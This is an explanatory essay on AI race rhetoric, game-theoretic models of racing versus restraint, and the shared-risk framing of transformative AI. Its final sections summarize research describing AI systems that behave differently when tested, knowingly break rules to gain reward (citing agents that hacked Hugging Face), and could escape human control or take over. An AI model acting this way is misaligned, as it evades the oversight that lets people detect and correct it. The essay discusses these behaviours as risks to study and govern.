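# Ways to convey the stakes of transformative AI without implying that the winner takes all

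## Why warnings about fast AI progress can encourage a race

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People who write about it usually distinguish two levels of ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly all of it. One well-known reason to think AI could move quickly from the first level to the second is that designing AI systems is itself cognitive work, so AI that did it well would help build its successor, which would do it better still. This feedback loop, in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates sharply, is called an intelligence explosion. A fast takeoff is a move from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in months or a few years. Researchers disagree about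 whether one is already under way.

A fast takeoff would leave governments little time to react, so people who think it likely have good reason to raise the alarm early. What they emphasize affects which response seems to follow. They can stress the danger that nobody will control the result, or the power that will go to whoever arrives first. On a winner-take-all framing, the first to build the technology gains nearly everything and the others lose. A government that accepts this framing has an obvious reason to hurry. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the spectre of an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations that want to benefit from it and control it.

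### From fast takeoff to racing

People who hear that AI may soon improve itself quickly can reason that a small lead may become a large one, and conclude that being first matters more than being careful.

A small lead could grow if AI systems speed up AI research. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival trails the leader by six months when the leader's AI systems take over the research and make it ten times faster. Even if the rival begins the same acceleration six months later, it will by then be five years of progress behind at the old pace, ten times the original gap. If the gap grows wide enough, the leader holds what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate every rival.

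Racing can make developers less cautious because testing a system takes time and computing power that they could spend on the next one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) treat racing as a willingness to sacrifice some safety for competitive advantage, a choice that they and others have analysed with game theory. How much safety a state would give up depends on how bad it thinks second place is. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials who find lagging behind a rival unacceptable could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways humans cannot stop or reverse.

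The case for racing depends on several unstated premises. The rival must be unable to steal or copy the leader's work. The leader must be able to turn advanced software into military or economic power before the rival catches up, and the rival must not try to stop it. The leader must also keep control of what it has built, since otherwise it gains nothing by being first. Someone who doubts any of these premises can accept that takeoff may be fast and still refuse to race.

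### The race frame in policy writing

Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the full argument linking fast AI progress to a race in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay released on 4 June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the essay's thesis. He expected AGI as soon as 2027 and, according to the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, vastly superhuman intelligence about a year later.

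The chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues from the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner put the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He thought superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year would bring ten or more years of progress, so a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead over Iraq. He thought such a lead would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, and that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He concluded that "the United States must win".

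The chapter is odd because its author clearly saw the danger of racing. He wrote that with a lead of only two months, the United States would almost certainly rush through its own intelligence explosion without any margin for safety. He therefore wanted a longer lead. With two years, the United States could spend part of the time on safety, for example by delaying six months at a critical moment. Once its victory was clear, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if China accepted rules against proliferation. He called the hope for an international safety treaty fanciful, because a state that secretly broke one could gain a decisive advantage within months.

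This remedy works only if the rival stays behind, but the argument gives the rival a strong reason to catch up. A Chinese official who accepted Aschenbrenner's premises would conclude that China must get ahead of the United States. Aschenbrenner told his readers to assume that China would make an all-out effort once Beijing grasped the stakes, and he expected a strong temptation to disable an enemy's computing clusters before it pulled ahead. If both governments believed the chapter, they would probably end up in the tight race that he most feared.

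In November of the same year, a similar proposal reached Congress, without the theory. It came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. The first of 32 recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. It describes AGI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to the usual meaning of AGI. It also recommends multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence-procurement rating that would give the project national priority. These measures address the programme's pace and scale, but wouldn't help if it succeeded and its operators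 could not control the result.

The Trump administration released its AI policy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. In the preamble, which Carvao (2025) quotes, the president wrote that breakthroughs in technologies such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power". The official introduction calls the plan "America's roadmap to win the race", and The Hill reported that senior officials compared the contest with the space race. The officials wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A country could want all of that without believing in an intelligence explosion. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen didn't need that belief either when he wrote, in an essay against AI safety regulation, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" (quoted in Transformer's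 *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*).

People would talk about an AI race even without warnings about takeoff, but the warnings add a larger prize and a deadline. A country might never get another chance if a rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, whereas a country that loses a contest over technical standards can try again in the next decade.

### What the race frame does to safety and regulation

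Academic criticism of this rhetoric is older than any of these documents. Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), finished one of the first papers on it, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, in November 2017. They looked at the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, and named two harms in particular: an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance, and a higher risk of conflict. They thought the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead the world in AI. They asked what the research community could do about these risks, and looked for other ways to frame the rush towards powerful AI that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress.

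Talk of an AI race can do harm before anyone is racing. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, takes up their warning that in fierce competition, ethical considerations start to look like obstacles to be removed. The talk can also start a race, because a government that hears its rival is racing spends more, and the rival then sees that spending. Contributors to a Cambridge essay collection, described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, argued that the arms-race framing gets its power more from this ability to fulfil itself than from its accuracy.

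Simulation games provide some evidence about the risk of conflict. In one of them, Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that running the game made its organisers considerably more worried about war. They had frequently seen very strong safety efforts fail because a state that was behind started a conflict to stop its adversary from locking in its hegemony and values. They also note that players portrayed China as at least as diligent about AI safety as the United States, so Chinese recklessness does not seem to explain the pattern. These are facilitators' impressions of role-play, and real governments have more to lose than players do. Players also came with existing ideas about AI races. This makes the games less reliable as forecasts, but they do suggest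 how people behave once they believe that the winner takes all.

Researchers have studied the effect on regulation most closely. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the international relations concept of securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, describes a very similar process in which the exceptional measure is to do without rules. Abiri argues that when policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, choices that have several legitimate answers become "binary questions of national survival", and leniency towards developers becomes the only patriotic option.

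Abiri calls the resulting doctrine the Regulation Sacrifice. It holds that every month gained adds more to national security than any reduction in risk through oversight, so a state should win first and deal with the risks later. He finds this doctrine in both the United States and China. In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing by saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules, and President Trump rescinded his predecessor's AI order as a threat to American leadership. In China, regulators dropped a plan for blanket licensing from their July 2023 rules on generative AI, though they kept content controls and security assessments. Abiri concedes that the evidence about Chinese motives is circumstantial, since Beijing deliberates in private. He blames the same logic for weak international agreements such as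 the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, in which the signatories' only binding commitment was to meet again.

It is unclear how much of this the framing caused. AI companies would prefer light regulation with or without China, and Abiri says the doctrine persists because it serves powerful interests. A better framing might therefore remove an excuse without changing those interests. Changing the framing still seems worthwhile, since legislators who would ignore a company's complaint about compliance costs may listen when the company talks about national survival.

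Abiri mainly argues that the sacrifice isn't worthwhile even on its own terms. It makes sense only if a burst of speed yields a durable lead, if rules slow developers enough to matter, and if arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. He cites figures from Stanford's AI Index as evidence that leads don't last. On the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, where users vote on competing answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. It fell even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Cheaper training and inference, open publication of models, and researchers who change employers all spread the technology.

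These are good reasons to doubt that a lead lasts in ordinary times. They bear less on a fast takeoff, because Aschenbrenner's argument needs a lead to last only until the leader's systems become superhuman, which might take months. Someone who expects a fast takeoff could therefore accept every number in Abiri's article and still want to race. Abiri does address Bostrom's claim that early movers gain compounding advantages through recursive improvement, while safety discoveries become public goods that laggards can use for free. Early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology, he argues, constrained bad actors and gave lasting advantages to the countries that complied. But none of those technologies could improve itself, so they are weak evidence about a fast takeoff. He has a stronger answer to a different argument for racing, that democracies must reach AGI first in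 order to build in good values before authoritarian states build in theirs. A state that got there first without strong safeguards, he writes, would immediately lose control of the technology as it spread, and its rivals could acquire and modify what it had made. That answer depends on how well a developer could guard its models, which nobody has settled.

### Three tests for an alternative

An alternative framing therefore has to persuade readers who take fast takeoff seriously and do not trust the other side. Three questions help to judge whether it can.

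1. Does it convey that change may come fast?
2. Does it leave a prize worth being first for?
3. Does it give a state that distrusts its rival a reason for restraint?

A warning needs to address speed because a government could avoid racing only because it doubts that a rapid AI takeoff will happen, and it would then be unprepared if one came. The warning also needs to address what the winner gets. If officials hear about the danger but still believe that developing transformative AI first and safely would bring dominance, they may conclude that their own country, which they will assume is the careful one, should get there before a careless rival. Appeals for restraint that depend on trust are also of little use to Washington and Beijing. Each would want a reason for restraint that holds even if the other might cheat, or a way to detect cheating.

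The winner-take-all framing conveys how fast AI could progress but does badly on the other tests. The first two tests also conflict, because warnings about fast progress can encourage a race. The faster AI might improve itself, the more a short lead seems to be worth. Governance researchers have proposed five other ways to describe the stakes: as a risk that all sides share, as a lead that no state could secure, as a project to build jointly, as gains to divide, and as a normal technology with no finish line.

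## How a belief about the stakes changes a state's reason to race

People who say that a state has no choice but to race usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. If the game is played only once, a state would break an agreement even if it were certain that its rival would keep it. Many critics of racing answer that AI is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint only if the other is restrained too. A state that was certain of its rival's restraint would then have no wish to cheat, and diplomats could concentrate on providing that certainty. The same countries and the same technology can produce either game, depending on how the countries rank the possible outcomes, and the way the stakes are framed can change that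 ranking.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

*Against racing to AGI* starts from the ranking of outcomes that supporters of racing seem to assume. In this ranking, a state's best outcome is to race alone, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give 4 points. Next come both sides holding back (3 points), both sides racing (2), and holding back while the rival races (0).

| Points for a state | Rival holds back | Rival races |
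|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 2 |

Each state scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points each, when they could have had 3 each if neither had raced. The points show only the order of preference, so both would still race if racing alone scored 400 points.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then cut the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because two hurried developers make a catastrophe more likely. They cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because arriving first may not bring domination. A state whose rival holds back now gets 3 points whether or not it races, so racing is no longer dominant. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, which makes the game a trust dilemma. They could have reached a trust dilemma without this last change, since racing alone only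 has to be slightly worse than mutual restraint.

Cutting the payoff for mutual racing does not by itself change a government's choice. One point is still better than none, so a government can agree that a race would be a disaster for everyone and still prefer to race. To change its choice, a warning has to change what the government expects from racing while its rival holds back. It can do this by raising doubts about domination or by pointing out that a state racing alone can also lose control of what it builds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, but they leave this out of their numbers.

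They also take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think no state is ever certain of this, and that a state's racing makes its rival more likely to race. This effect matters more in a trust dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side's choice in a trust dilemma depends on what it expects the other to do.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already reached the same conclusion from the racers' own premises. They argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states care above all about survival, then a race raises the risks of war between great powers, of losing control and of damage to liberal democracy. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, give a different argument for seeing AI as a stag hunt. They point out that one country's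 use of an AI model need not stop another from using it, as with the openly licensed models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and infer that cooperation has more to offer than rivalry. That is plausible for commercial software, but it won't persuade someone who expects superintelligence to bring military dominance, which two rivals cannot both have.

### A model that includes the size of the stakes

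Working out how bad loss of control would have to be before a state preferred restraint requires the sizes of the payoffs, not just their ranking. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a May preprint that has not been peer reviewed, supplies them. Most of its seven authors work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and Dung is one of the others. Two have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so the assumptions deserve a close look, and the mathematics is simple enough to check.

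Two states each choose to pause or to race. The model then distinguishes three results for a state:

- It wins safely, which is worth 1.
- It loses safely to a rival that keeps control of its AI, which is worth 1 − W. W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0, where coming second is as good as coming first, to 1, where the winner takes all.
- Somebody loses control, which costs both states C. Because a safe win is worth 1, a C of 3 means that uncontrolled superintelligence is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

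The safety level s is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing state that wins has a 15% risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, though they note that median estimates for human extinction are often nearer 5%.

Two more quantities determine who wins. The capability gap Δ is the lead of the frontrunner over the laggard. The other quantity, σ, is what Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

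P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost equivalent to raising its capability by 1 − s, so more safety means less speed. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether and when superintelligence is possible. But one of the two states always wins in their formulas, so σ works more like luck. The higher σ is, the less a lead in capability determines which state wins.

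Write s₁ for a state's own safety level and s₂ for its rival's. The state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + P(lose) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C].

The first bracket covers the state's own victory, which is safe with probability s₁ and catastrophic otherwise. The second covers the rival's victory in the same way. A state compares this sum for pausing and for racing, and the comparison gives two thresholds for C. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ, with s the safety level of a race. If the rival pauses, the state does best to pause when

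C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.

If the rival races, the state does best to pause when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Roussel and colleagues call these the cooperation threshold and the unilateral break threshold. Each state has its own pair of thresholds because the laggard's rival is more likely to win.

The value of C determines which of four strategic worlds the two states are in. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, a race is the only stable outcome. In Trust, it is stable for both states to pause or for both to race, and the result depends on what each expects of the other. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

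### A worked example

Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner takes all (W = 1), a race has s = 0.85, and σ = 0.1. The figures in the rest of this example are calculated from the paper's formulas.

If both states pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win and there is no risk of catastrophe. If one of them races instead, its chance of winning is 81.8%. This includes a 69.5% chance of a safe win and a 12.3% chance of catastrophe, in which it wins but loses control. Racing raises its chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points, which is worth the added risk unless C is at least about 1.59.

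If the rival is already racing, however, a state that joins in has a 42.5% chance of a safe win and a 15% risk of catastrophe. If it pauses, its chance of a safe win falls to 18.2%, but the risk of catastrophe falls only to 12.3%, because the reckless rival will probably win. Pausing therefore lowers the chance of a safe win by 24.3 percentage points and the risk of catastrophe by 2.7, so it makes sense only if C is at least about 8.86.

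When C is below 1.59, then, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is above 8.86, each would pause even if the other raced. Between those values they are in a trust dilemma, where a state should pause if it is confident enough that its rival will. The formulas put the required confidence at 79% when C = 2, 48% when C = 3 and 20% when C = 5. A state that fears loss of control more therefore needs less trust in its rival to pause, which matters for two governments that have little trust in each other.

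The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Two equal states | Pause if rival pauses | Pause even if rival races | Confidence in rival needed at C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 | C ≥ 1.59 | C ≥ 8.86 | 48% |
| W lowered to 0.7 | C ≥ 0.81 | C ≥ 5.91 | 23% |
| Luck raised to σ = 0.2 | C ≥ 0.76 | C ≥ 2.16 | none |
| Riskier race, s = 0.7 | C ≥ 0.58 | C ≥ 21.3 | 27% |
| Less risky race, s = 0.95 | C ≥ 2.93 | C ≥ 5.16 | 95% |

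Lowering the winner's advantage helps in every respect, and so does more luck, because a state has less reason to give up safety for speed if speed may not decide the result. A riskier race has mixed effects. With a 30% risk of catastrophe, a state whose rival pauses has a strong reason to pause as well, and the cooperation threshold drops to 0.58. But a racer that cuts more corners also goes faster in this model, so a state that pauses alone has less than a 5% chance of winning and barely reduces the danger. It would pause against a racer only if C were above 21. The outcome therefore depends on trust over a much wider range of beliefs, even though a state with C = 3 needs less trust than before.

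The row for the less risky race describes someone who takes the 5% estimate as the risk of racing. At C = 3, this person would barely prefer mutual restraint, and would want to be almost sure that the rival would hold back too. Much of the disagreement about racing could come from different estimates of this risk, even among people who value survival and power the same way.

The world of Subversion becomes possible when the contest is unequal. Under the assumptions in the first row, a frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice, and it will pause even against a racing laggard once C reaches about 1.35. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the frontrunner pauses, and it gives up that chance only if C is at least 3.56. If C is 2, the frontrunner therefore pauses and the laggard races. This is awkward for Aschenbrenner's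 plan to build a lead and use part of it for safety, because the laggard has most to gain from racing during the pause. Once C passes 3.56, the laggard pauses too. It doesn't need to trust the frontrunner, because it can see that the frontrunner will pause in any case.

The laggard's temptation also depends on how hostile the two sides are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of races to deploy risky technology, a laggard that is only moderately adversarial or not very capable doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader.

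### What counts as a pause

The word "moratorium" in Roussel and colleagues' paper can be misleading. If both states pause in their model, superintelligence still arrives, one state wins, and the other gets only 1 − W. Mutual pausing is therefore a slow race with perfect safety. This fits a temporary halt until developers know how to keep control much better than a lasting ban, under which neither state would win or come second.

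*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, models the other case. If both sides pause, neither builds anything and both get 0. If one side races, it either wins or loses control of the AI. If its rival pauses, a state should therefore pause too when the chance of losing control, multiplied by how bad that would be, exceeds the chance of keeping control, multiplied by the value of winning. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the state should pause when the risk is above 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, when the risk is above 1%.

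The post replies to Hunter Ash, who had argued that arms control cannot work for AGI the way it has for nuclear weapons. A country can build a nuclear bomb without using it, and can retaliate if attacked. Ash thinks that building AGI is the same act as using it, and that a country that held back could not retaliate against a rival that secretly succeeded. He concluded that restraint makes sense only for people whose probability of doom is "well north of 50%". On the post's assumptions, that conclusion holds only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

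The post's cooperation threshold does not depend on how much a state fears losing, because a state cannot lose to a rival that really holds back. In Roussel and colleagues' model the fear does matter, because a state can pause alongside its rival and still come second. This gives anyone trying to persuade a government that fears coming second a reason to propose an arrangement in which nobody does. In the post's model, the fear matters again once the government doubts that its rival will hold back, because the best response to a rival that races is to race too, at any risk of doom short of certainty. The post's author accepts this and says that the hard part of an agreement is verification and assurance.

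RAND, the American research organisation where two mathematicians devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, has a model that agrees on this point. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two equal countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI receives A and the second receives B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x of being first, where x is below 0.5. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

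(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c,

and in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the same two stable outcomes as a trust dilemma, when c is the larger side. The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not. Since x cannot be below 0, c never has to exceed half the gap between first and second place for mutual restraint to become stable.

Despite its title, the RAND report finds that whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether countries believe that the danger outweighs the gain. But however large c becomes, no country in this model would hold back while its rival accelerated. Both suffer c as soon as either accelerates, even if the careful country wins the race, so a country that holds back alone does not make itself safer. Roussel and colleagues allow the careful state to win and prevent the catastrophe, which is why their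 model has a threshold for unilateral restraint. Even so, that threshold was more than five times as high as the one for mutual restraint in their worked example.

The three models therefore imply that a warning about AI can much more easily give a state a reason to join in restraint than a reason to hold back alone. Abraham and colleagues conclude from this that an agreement needs ways for each country to see what the other is doing.

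### Time, information and the number of racers

A one-off choice is a crude model of a contest that lasts years, and Roussel and colleagues list this first among their limitations. Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated game, which ends when AGI arrives. In each round, there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries collect the ordinary returns on their AI investment and choose again. Cooperation is easier to sustain if a steady pace brings better ordinary returns than a hurried one.

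In the repeated game, a warning that AGI is close also increases the weight a country gives to the long-run gain from racing, or the loss from its danger, relative to ordinary returns. This weight is (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in the next round. If countries think there is a 10% chance that it arrives, the weight is about 0.11. If they think the chance is 50%, the weight is 1, or nine times as much. The effect on racing depends on the balance of gain and danger the country already sees. News that AGI is close will make a country that mainly fears losing keener to race, and one that mainly fears catastrophe keener on restraint.

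In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) suggests that risks accumulating on the way to AGI, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

In the earliest of these models, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first AI and save time by skimping on safety. The paper, which appeared as a journal article in 2016, reports that extra teams and extra enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Enmity works much like W in the newer model. Roussel and colleagues made two main changes. They replaced a sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing, and they let C exceed 1, so that a catastrophe can be worse than a safe win is good. They say the two changes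 together produce the worlds of Trust and Subversion, which the older model lacks.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023; final version 2024) finds a more mixed effect for states. Two states that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they discover a wide gap, but harder if they discover a narrow one. This complicates the case for openness. Verifying that a rival is keeping to an agreement builds the confidence that states need in a trust dilemma, but learning that the rival is only slightly behind could encourage a state to race harder. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that each side is keeping to the agreement without revealing how capable its systems are, but that may be hard to arrange.

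Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. A low σ in Roussel and colleagues' model has the same effect.

Roussel and colleagues expect, based on the work of Armstrong and colleagues, that more racers would probably leave less room for a moratorium. They treat each country as a single decision-maker, although a president facing an election may have priorities other than the nation's survival. They also end the game when the first superintelligence arrives, though the losing state might go on to build its own and lose control of it. If that could happen, winning would be worth less, and pausing alone might be worth less too.

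### What each framing tries to change

The models make it possible to specify how a description of AI is meant to change a government's reasoning. Each alternative to the winner-take-all framing mainly affects the government's estimate of one or two quantities in the models.

| Framing | What it tries to change in the model |
|---|---|
| A risk that all sides share | Raises C and lowers the safety (s) that a state expects from a race |
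| A lead that no state could secure | Lowers W, or the chance that racing brings a usable victory |
| A project to build jointly | Lowers W and makes a rival's choices easier to see |
| Gains to divide | Lowers W |
| A normal technology | Lowers W, and usually C too |

Lowering W can be enough to make mutual restraint stable, without making anyone more afraid of a catastrophe. In the worked example with equal states, Roussel and colleagues' formulas again imply that mutual restraint is stable when W is below about 0.39, even if C is 0, meaning that a catastrophe is no worse than losing a winner-take-all race. Below about 0.10, a state would pause even if its rival kept racing. However, it is difficult to make such a low W believable to people who expect a fast takeoff.

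A fast takeoff probably changes several quantities at once. It raises W if a small lead quickly becomes a large one, and it makes the race more decisive. It may also raise C, since there would be little time to recover if superintelligence escaped control soon after human-level AI arrived. It could lower s because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use systems at each level of capability for safety work before better ones replace them. They add that an intelligence explosion increases the risk of losing control. Abraham and colleagues assume that the reward and the danger are independent, but say that a link between them could change what countries do.

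A message that conveys only part of this can do harm. On the worked example's other assumptions, a government that believes W is 0.7 and C is 2 would pause if it thought its rival at least 42% likely to do the same. If someone convinces it that takeoff will be fast, and it concludes only that the winner will take all, its estimate of W rises to 1 and the threshold rises to 79%. If it also comes to believe that C is 4, the threshold falls to 31%. Its estimate of C would have to reach about 3.3 to offset the higher W. These values are illustrations, and nobody has measured what any government believes about W or C. But they show why a speaker who stresses how quickly the leader will pull away needs to be at least as convincing about loss of control.

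In the model, C measures the catastrophe against the value of a safe win, so a speaker who makes winning sound better lowers C without saying anything about the danger. A commenter under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly objects that winning could be as good as doom would be bad, and that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely. A speech that promises the winner astonishing wealth and also warns of extinction may therefore leave listeners about as willing to race as before.

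A framing also has to persuade both sides. Roussel and colleagues give the two states the same C, but real governments may disagree about it. Suppose that either Washington or Beijing comes to believe that C is 3 while the other thinks it is 1, with everything else as in the first row of the table of thresholds. The government that thinks C is 1 races whatever its rival does, because 1 is below 1.59. The government that believes C is 3 would have paused alongside its rival, but it would need a C of 8.86 to pause alone, so it also races if it knows what the other government believes.

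## The shared-risk framing

Under the shared-risk framing, a race to superintelligence has no human winner, because a system that escapes its developer's control endangers the developer as much as the rival. When the US-China commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, MIT physicist Max Tegmark replied, "An AGI race is a suicide race" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, 2026).

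### Thin ice and wooden horses

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, made the argument for general readers in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a May 2023 essay in Time. She wrote that in a classic arms race, two sides spend heavily on weapons and neither gains on the other, but a side that stops will lose, and one side could in theory get ahead and win. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, so rushing can be the losing move. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that although a sprint might break the ice and drown them all, he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might try it.

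Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race even when the situation doesn't reward it, just as chess champions can play furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. So the fact that AI companies are racing, and say so, doesn't show that the incentives favour speed. People who assume they do use them to excuse large risks to others, and give up on coordination because they think any rival that slowed down would lose out. Grace instead compares the situation to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each determined to get one inside before its enemies do, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers.

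The two images explain different parts of the claim. A city that lets in the Trojan horse mainly ruins itself, so the first image gives a selfish state a reason to hesitate. A sprinter who breaks thin ice drowns the others too, so the second shows why each runner should care what the rest do. Neither image covers the possibility that one runner crosses safely and can then dictate to the others, which is the outcome that people who expect a decisive strategic advantage are racing for.

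### What follows from the racers' own premises

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant these people their premises about military advantage and survival, then ask what else must be true. Superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement or step in while they still had time. It would also have to be able to defeat a nuclear power's capacity to retaliate. A state racing for such a weapon would face three dangers in succession.

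A state that hoped to dominate its rivals through transformative AI would first have to finish building it. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack before then, and this danger is central to the mutual-vulnerability framing. If the rival could steal the research instead, it would have less reason to attack, but the leading state would lose its lead.

The state would then have to control the system it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely the state is to fail. They point out that a system able to overwhelm every other military could also overwhelm its developer's, so anyone who thinks the prize is that large must think the possible disaster is equally large.

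Finally, victory could endanger the winning country's own citizens. The few people in command of the system would have as decisive an advantage over their compatriots as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. To be safe for a democracy, the system would need to refuse unlawful orders from its own operators, as soldiers should. Designing it that way would take political and legal work as well as engineering, and a hurried, secret project leaves little room for any of it. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be preferable to Chinese dominance if the United States kept its liberal character, but they doubt that it would.

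*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, gives a slightly different list. If the United States races, it could lose to China, provoke a war, or lose control of the technology. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. Scholars of international relations usually describe a world of states with no authority above them. A country with superintelligence could put itself above the others, but an AI that escaped human control might take that position instead. Rendall and colleagues think any analysis that ignores this possibility is drastically incomplete.

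They also explain why control might fail. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour. They can see what a system does but mostly not why, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. Rendall and colleagues cite the reports on OpenAI's agents, which hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, as evidence that AI already knowingly breaks rules to get reward. A superintelligence could harm people without being hostile, by using resources they need, much as the builders of a dam flood an anthill.

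### Why faster progress counts against racing

The shared-risk framing can describe fast takeoff without making speed sound attractive. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage makes loss of control more likely, as well as more serious. To dominate everyone, a new system would have to beat all militaries and every other advanced AI system of its time. That is much easier to imagine if AI improves extremely fast around the point of superintelligence, for example because AI has taken over AI research.

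If the winner would take all, developers would probably have very little time to learn to control what they had built. Methods that worked on one generation of AI might not work on a much more capable one. Suppose a developer needs three months to check whether its controls still work on a new generation. If generations arrive once a year, it can check each one before building the next, but if they arrive monthly, it will have built three more by the time it has checked the first. It could wait, but a close rival might then overtake it.

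In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

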